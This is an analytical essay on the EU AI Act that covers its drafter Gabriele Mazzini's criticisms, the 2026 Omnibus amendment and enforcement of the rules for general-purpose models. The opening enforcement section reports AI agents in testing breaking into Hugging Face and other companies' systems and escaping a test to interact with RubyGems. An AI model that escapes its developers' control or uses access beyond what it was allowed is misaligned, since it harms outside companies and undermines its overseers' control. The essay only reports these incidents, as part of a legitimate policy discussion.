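The EU left the systemic-risk rules unchanged when it amended the Act in summer 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, but it delayed the high-risk rules, which Mazzini and his colleagues had designed. This suggests that the model rules, though added late, were at least workable enough to keep. It does not prove that they were better made than the high-risk rules, because the standards that high-risk providers needed were not ready.

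The Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models during their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

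By then the Office had a serious case to deal with, because in July AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Google also disclosed that their models had entered outside companies' systems during security tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told the providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

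Lawyers are less sure that the Act reaches this far. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. Some of the incidents involved models still in testing. The Commission replies that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If Gori's doubts are justified, the weakness comes at least as much from Mazzini's choice in 2021 to base the Act on product law as from the rush in 2023.

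Others accept that the powers exist but doubt that the Commission will use them well. Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei told Soares that the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and expertise. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that Voss has criticised the Commission's enforcement, including against companies that do too little to avoid losing control of their models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, maintains that the Act is sufficient. Yet the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

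These events weaken Mazzini's complaint about hypothetical risks. He made it before they happened, and they were far from apocalyptic, but models escaping their developers' control and attacking other companies is the kind of danger the upper tier was meant to address. His complaint about vagueness is stronger, because experts still disagree about whether the Act covers a model in testing, more than two years after it became law.

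In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for full enforcement. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations. For example, they say the AI Office relies largely on the provider to report that a model's compute use has crossed 10^25 FLOP.

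## Why he left, and what he says is wrong with the Act

Mazzini left the Commission in July 2024, after seven years. That autumn he gave an interview to the podcast SHIFT at the TEDAI conference in Vienna. According to the notes to SHIFT's *Architect of the EU AI Act Expresses Concerns* (2024), he quit because he was worried about how the EU would implement the Act and how it would affect European competitiveness. The producers wrote that summary, not Mazzini, but it fits the timing. Negotiators had settled the content of the law in December 2023, so his department's main remaining job was to implement it.

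In January 2024, while still a Commission official, Mazzini became a Fellow of MIT Connection Science, a research initiative. He later became a research affiliate of the MIT Media Lab. Both EY and Mazzini's own slides also describe him as an adviser, but neither names a client, so it is impossible to tell whether this work affects his views.

### How his view hardened

On 1 August 2024, the day the Act entered into force, a Bloomberg columnist quoted Mazzini saying that "the regulatory bar may have been placed too high". According to Androuët's parliamentary question, he feared that legal uncertainty would paralyse European firms and help the American technology giants. He was still fairly relaxed about the law that year. In Vienna he told the Austrian outlet Trending Topics that the existing rules were "way more than enough" (*AI Act Architect*), and in November he advised business leaders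 not to panic (Aurora Live, *AI Regulation*, 2024).

By spring 2025 he was calling the EU's model too complex, too broad and too rigid, but he told Spence that he still believed in the value of regulating AI.

Five months later he told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the EU should "stop it and undo what already applies—or change it substantially" (English version published by Silicon Continent). He added that he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all. In the same week Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, asked only for a suspension of the high-risk rules.

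The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In the NZZ interview, Mazzini also said it would have been better to close specific legal gaps, which is still regulation. In his slides from the month before, he listed "regulating a technology" among the difficulties of an AI law and wrote that "use is what matters". He probably objects more to a law about AI as such than to rules for particular uses of it. Even so, his call to undo rules already in force was new.

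The Act itself had not changed since he left, but the amount of guidance around it and the politics had. His slides quote Draghi on the need to benefit from AI instead of restraining it, and the American government's AI plan on the dangers of red tape. They also list competitiveness and "European sovereignty" as reasons to treat AI as a necessity and not just a risk.

The NZZ interview is his latest known statement on the Act. It came two months before the Commission proposed amending the Act, so his opinion of the proposal is unknown.

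### What the negotiators added

Mazzini told Spence that Parliament and the Council "kept adding" to the proposal instead of refining it. The complaint is mainly about Parliament, since the Council mostly wanted to narrow the text. Parliament's two lead committees had some 3,000 amendments to debate in June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments to protect fundamental rights*.

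Members of Parliament answer that the proposal had gaps. At that debate Brando Benifei said it lacked a crucial element, an assessment of a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before anyone uses it. Karen Melchior, who negotiated for the liberal Renew group in the legal affairs committee, writes in *AI Act* that the Commission's ban on biometric mass surveillance was "riddled with loopholes".

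Benifei and Melchior are both politicians defending their own work. Benifei's point has independent support, since Alessandro Mantelero had made a similar one within weeks of the proposal's publication. Melchior's point is a weaker defence of the final text, because Parliament did not get the complete ban it had voted for. The police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, subject to safeguards.

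Mazzini was also closer to these negotiations than his criticism suggests. An OECD speaker page describes him as the "principal advisor" during the talks with Parliament and the Council. He may well have lost many arguments in that role, but he has not said publicly which additions he opposed at the time.

Some of what he and others now criticise was in the proposal from the start.

| Subject | Commission proposal, 2021 | Final Act, 2024 |
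|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Four | Eight |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | Duty to inform people | Banned, with exceptions |
| Recruitment software | High-risk | High-risk |
| Software that assesses students | High-risk | High-risk, with broader wording |
| Exemption for small firms | Only for credit scoring for their own use | None |
| One law for all sectors | Yes | Yes |

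Mazzini defends the decision on recruitment, telling Spence that there was "sound reasoning" behind it and citing Amazon's experience with a biased hiring system. But he questions whether the requirements are specific enough for so many different applications, and whether small recruitment-software companies can meet them without technical standards. Both problems date from the 2021 design.

Silicon Continent says that the Act's high-risk categories and its many authorities date from before the rush over ChatGPT. It is partly right about the authorities. The proposal already provided for a European board and for national supervisors in every member state, but the scientific panel and the advisory forum came later.

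### The two bans he objects to

Mazzini singles out two of the four bans added during the negotiations. One forbids using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education. He calls it too rigid, and says such systems could keep students engaged, personalise their lessons and support mental health interventions. He thinks the GDPR's rules on profiling already gave enough protection.

Article 5 of the Act exempts systems intended for medical or safety reasons. Mazzini mentions this exception, though he describes it as being for "health", which is broader than "medical". The exception covers at least some of the mental health uses he has in mind.

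The Act also defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The ban therefore covers a tutoring program that watches a pupil's face for signs of frustration, but probably not one that slows down after several wrong answers. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who will not bring an adaptive tutor to Europe because it would soon be illegal there. By the essay's own account, however, the law bans only the emotion-reading feature. The rest of the product would be high-risk, so he could sell it if he met the requirements.

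In recital 44, the legislature justified the ban on the grounds that the science behind emotion recognition is doubtful and that employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring. That power makes it hard for an employee to refuse. Mazzini would prefer "well-defined and adaptable safeguards", but he defended the lists in his own proposal by arguing that companies need black-and-white rules, which a ban provides.

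The other ban is on biometric categorisation systems, which use a person's biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Mazzini objects that a developer may need to detect race to find and correct racial bias. He told Spence that the rule "applies regardless of context or outcome".

That is inaccurate. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, nor the categorisation of biometric data in law enforcement. It therefore does not stop a company from labelling lawfully acquired photographs by ethnic group to check that its face recognition works equally well for everyone. Separately, the Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, when they need it to detect and correct bias.

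His objection does hold for a deployed system that infers the race of each person it deals with to adjust its decisions. The Act bans this even if the aim is to prevent discrimination. But most work on bias happens on datasets, where the exception gives developers what he says they lack.

### Small firms

The Act gives small companies lower fees for conformity assessments, simpler documentation forms and their own channels for advice. They also get access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies test their systems under an authority's supervision. Mazzini told Spence that these measures help but do not "fundamentally shift the burden", and he doubts that authorities will have the capacity to run the sandboxes well. He wanted companies below a certain turnover to be exempt from some duties.

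Commissioner Henna Virkkunen defended the Act in general terms in January 2025. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2025), she told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems are not subject to the Act's main obligations, and that many high-risk systems need only a self-assessment. This is true, but it does little to help a start-up whose only product is a recruitment tool. The start-up avoids an outside assessor's fee but must still meet the requirements.

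A better reply to Mazzini is that a company's turnover is a poor measure of how much harm its system can do, since five people can write software that rejects 100,000 job applicants. He concedes that small companies can build harmful systems and argues that a tiered approach could still be safe, but he has not said which duties a small firm could skip. That matters because it would be easy to justify excusing the firm from some paperwork, but not from checking its data for bias.

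He also fears, more broadly, that these costs will hold Europe back. The figures that other critics cite do not establish this. Androuët notes that the EU and the UK together produced only 2 per cent of AI patents granted between 2010 and 2022, but the Act did not exist then. Silicon Continent compares 40 large models from American companies in 2024 with three from the EU, but none of the Act's obligations applied that year. Europe was behind for other reasons. The Act could still make things worse, which is all Mazzini claims. Mazzini, the Act's lead drafter, told Spence that the risk of companies moving abroad came up only "in passing" while the EU was preparing the law.

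### One law for every sector

Mazzini told Spence that if he were advising governments today, he would start sector by sector. He would regulate a very small number of clearly defined high-risk uses and build up supervision gradually. He adds in his slides that much EU law already applied to AI when the Commission began its work.

The European Commission answers on its *AI Act* page that existing law gives some protection but not enough. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so someone turned down for a job or a benefit may not be able to tell whether the system treated them unfairly.

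A sectoral approach would also have been difficult in practice. Banks have supervisors who could take on credit scoring, but recruitment software has no comparable regulator, so lawmakers would have had to create one or rely on discrimination law, which mostly helps people after the harm has happened. Mazzini thinks recruitment belongs on the high-risk list and accepts that a sectoral approach would have needed strong coordination.

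Fredrik Erixon goes further than Mazzini. He doubts that any law about one technology can turn people's rights into workable requirements when the technology keeps changing and comes in so many forms. If he is right, the Act would have had this problem even if Parliament and the Council had adopted the proposal unchanged.

Erixon also argues that companies feel the combined effect of many laws, including the GDPR, the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act, so fixing the AI Act alone would achieve little. He remembers Mazzini trying to make this point in the early discussions, but says the analyses behind the proposal had very little about it. In his slides, however, Mazzini says the draft had a "relatively clean relationship" with other EU law, and he lists this relationship among the things that became more complex afterwards.

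### The follow-up work

In his slides, Mazzini counts the further work that the Act requires. He finds over 70 tasks for the Commission to carry out or oversee, not including the work of the member states. The Commission has 24 powers to adopt further acts, 12 for delegated acts and 12 for implementing acts. It must also produce nine sets of guidelines and five templates. The guidelines on the banned practices are 135 pages long, compared with 144 pages for the Act itself.

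The count is a crude measure of the burden on companies. Some of these documents reduce the uncertainty he complains of, and he considers at least one of the powers crucial, the one over the compute threshold.

It works much better as a measure of how much the EU had to finish before companies could comply, and events have proved him right on this point. The standards for high-risk systems and many national authorities were late. The legislature conceded in 2026 that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected". However, the delays affected the high-risk rules, the part of the Act that owes most to his own draft and its reliance on technical standards.

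### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed to amend the Act on 19 November 2025. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) reports that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision. Rights groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now objected because they had lobbied hard for the Act and feared losing what they had won. Silicon Continent had predicted two months earlier that the Commission would not admit error. Parliament and the Council nevertheless adopted the amendment in June 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

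The European Union's Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the high-risk rules. They will apply to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moves from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

This is much less than Mazzini asked for, and Erixon had warned against this kind of pause. He thought a delay of one or two years would be too short to help Europe catch up, and that a pause does not improve a law. The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act needs built-in ways to revise it as its effects become known. The law firm White & Case tells its clients in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the extra time does not materially reduce the work.

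For some companies it does. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply can generally stay there without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old dates, but under the new ones it may not have to until its provider changes its design significantly.

The amendment did more than delay the rules, and it goes part of the way towards several of Mazzini's other demands.

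**Small firms.** The 2024 Act let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, set up a simplified quality management system. The Omnibus extends this to all small and medium-sized companies. It also gives "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category, some of the relief smaller firms already had, including simpler documentation and lower penalties. A recruitment start-up with 30 employees will have less paperwork, but it must still meet the requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy. The Act still does not exempt companies on the basis of turnover.

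Machinery leaves the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. The legislature calls this a move "to a sectoral approach". For other products, such as medical devices and toys, the Commission may switch off individual duties where the sector's own law protects people equally well. None of this affects recruitment, education or the other uses in Annex III. Erixon wants a review of all the rules together. A separate "fitness check" of the cumulative effect of EU digital law may come closer to that, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes it as the Commission's next step.

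Both of the bans he criticised remain. The Omnibus widens the permission to use sensitive data to counter bias, which now covers companies that deploy high-risk systems and, where strictly necessary, providers and deployers of other AI. It also adds a ninth ban, effective from December 2026, on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Mazzini complained to Spence of a tendency to prohibit things too early, but this ban is more flexible than the two he dislikes. A provider whose general image generator could be misused to make such material still complies if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards.

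In amending the Act, the legislature removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts and created three new powers to adopt delegated acts. It also asked for more guidance, including guidelines by August 2027 on how to combine the Act with product law. The amendment takes up another 41 pages of the Official Journal.
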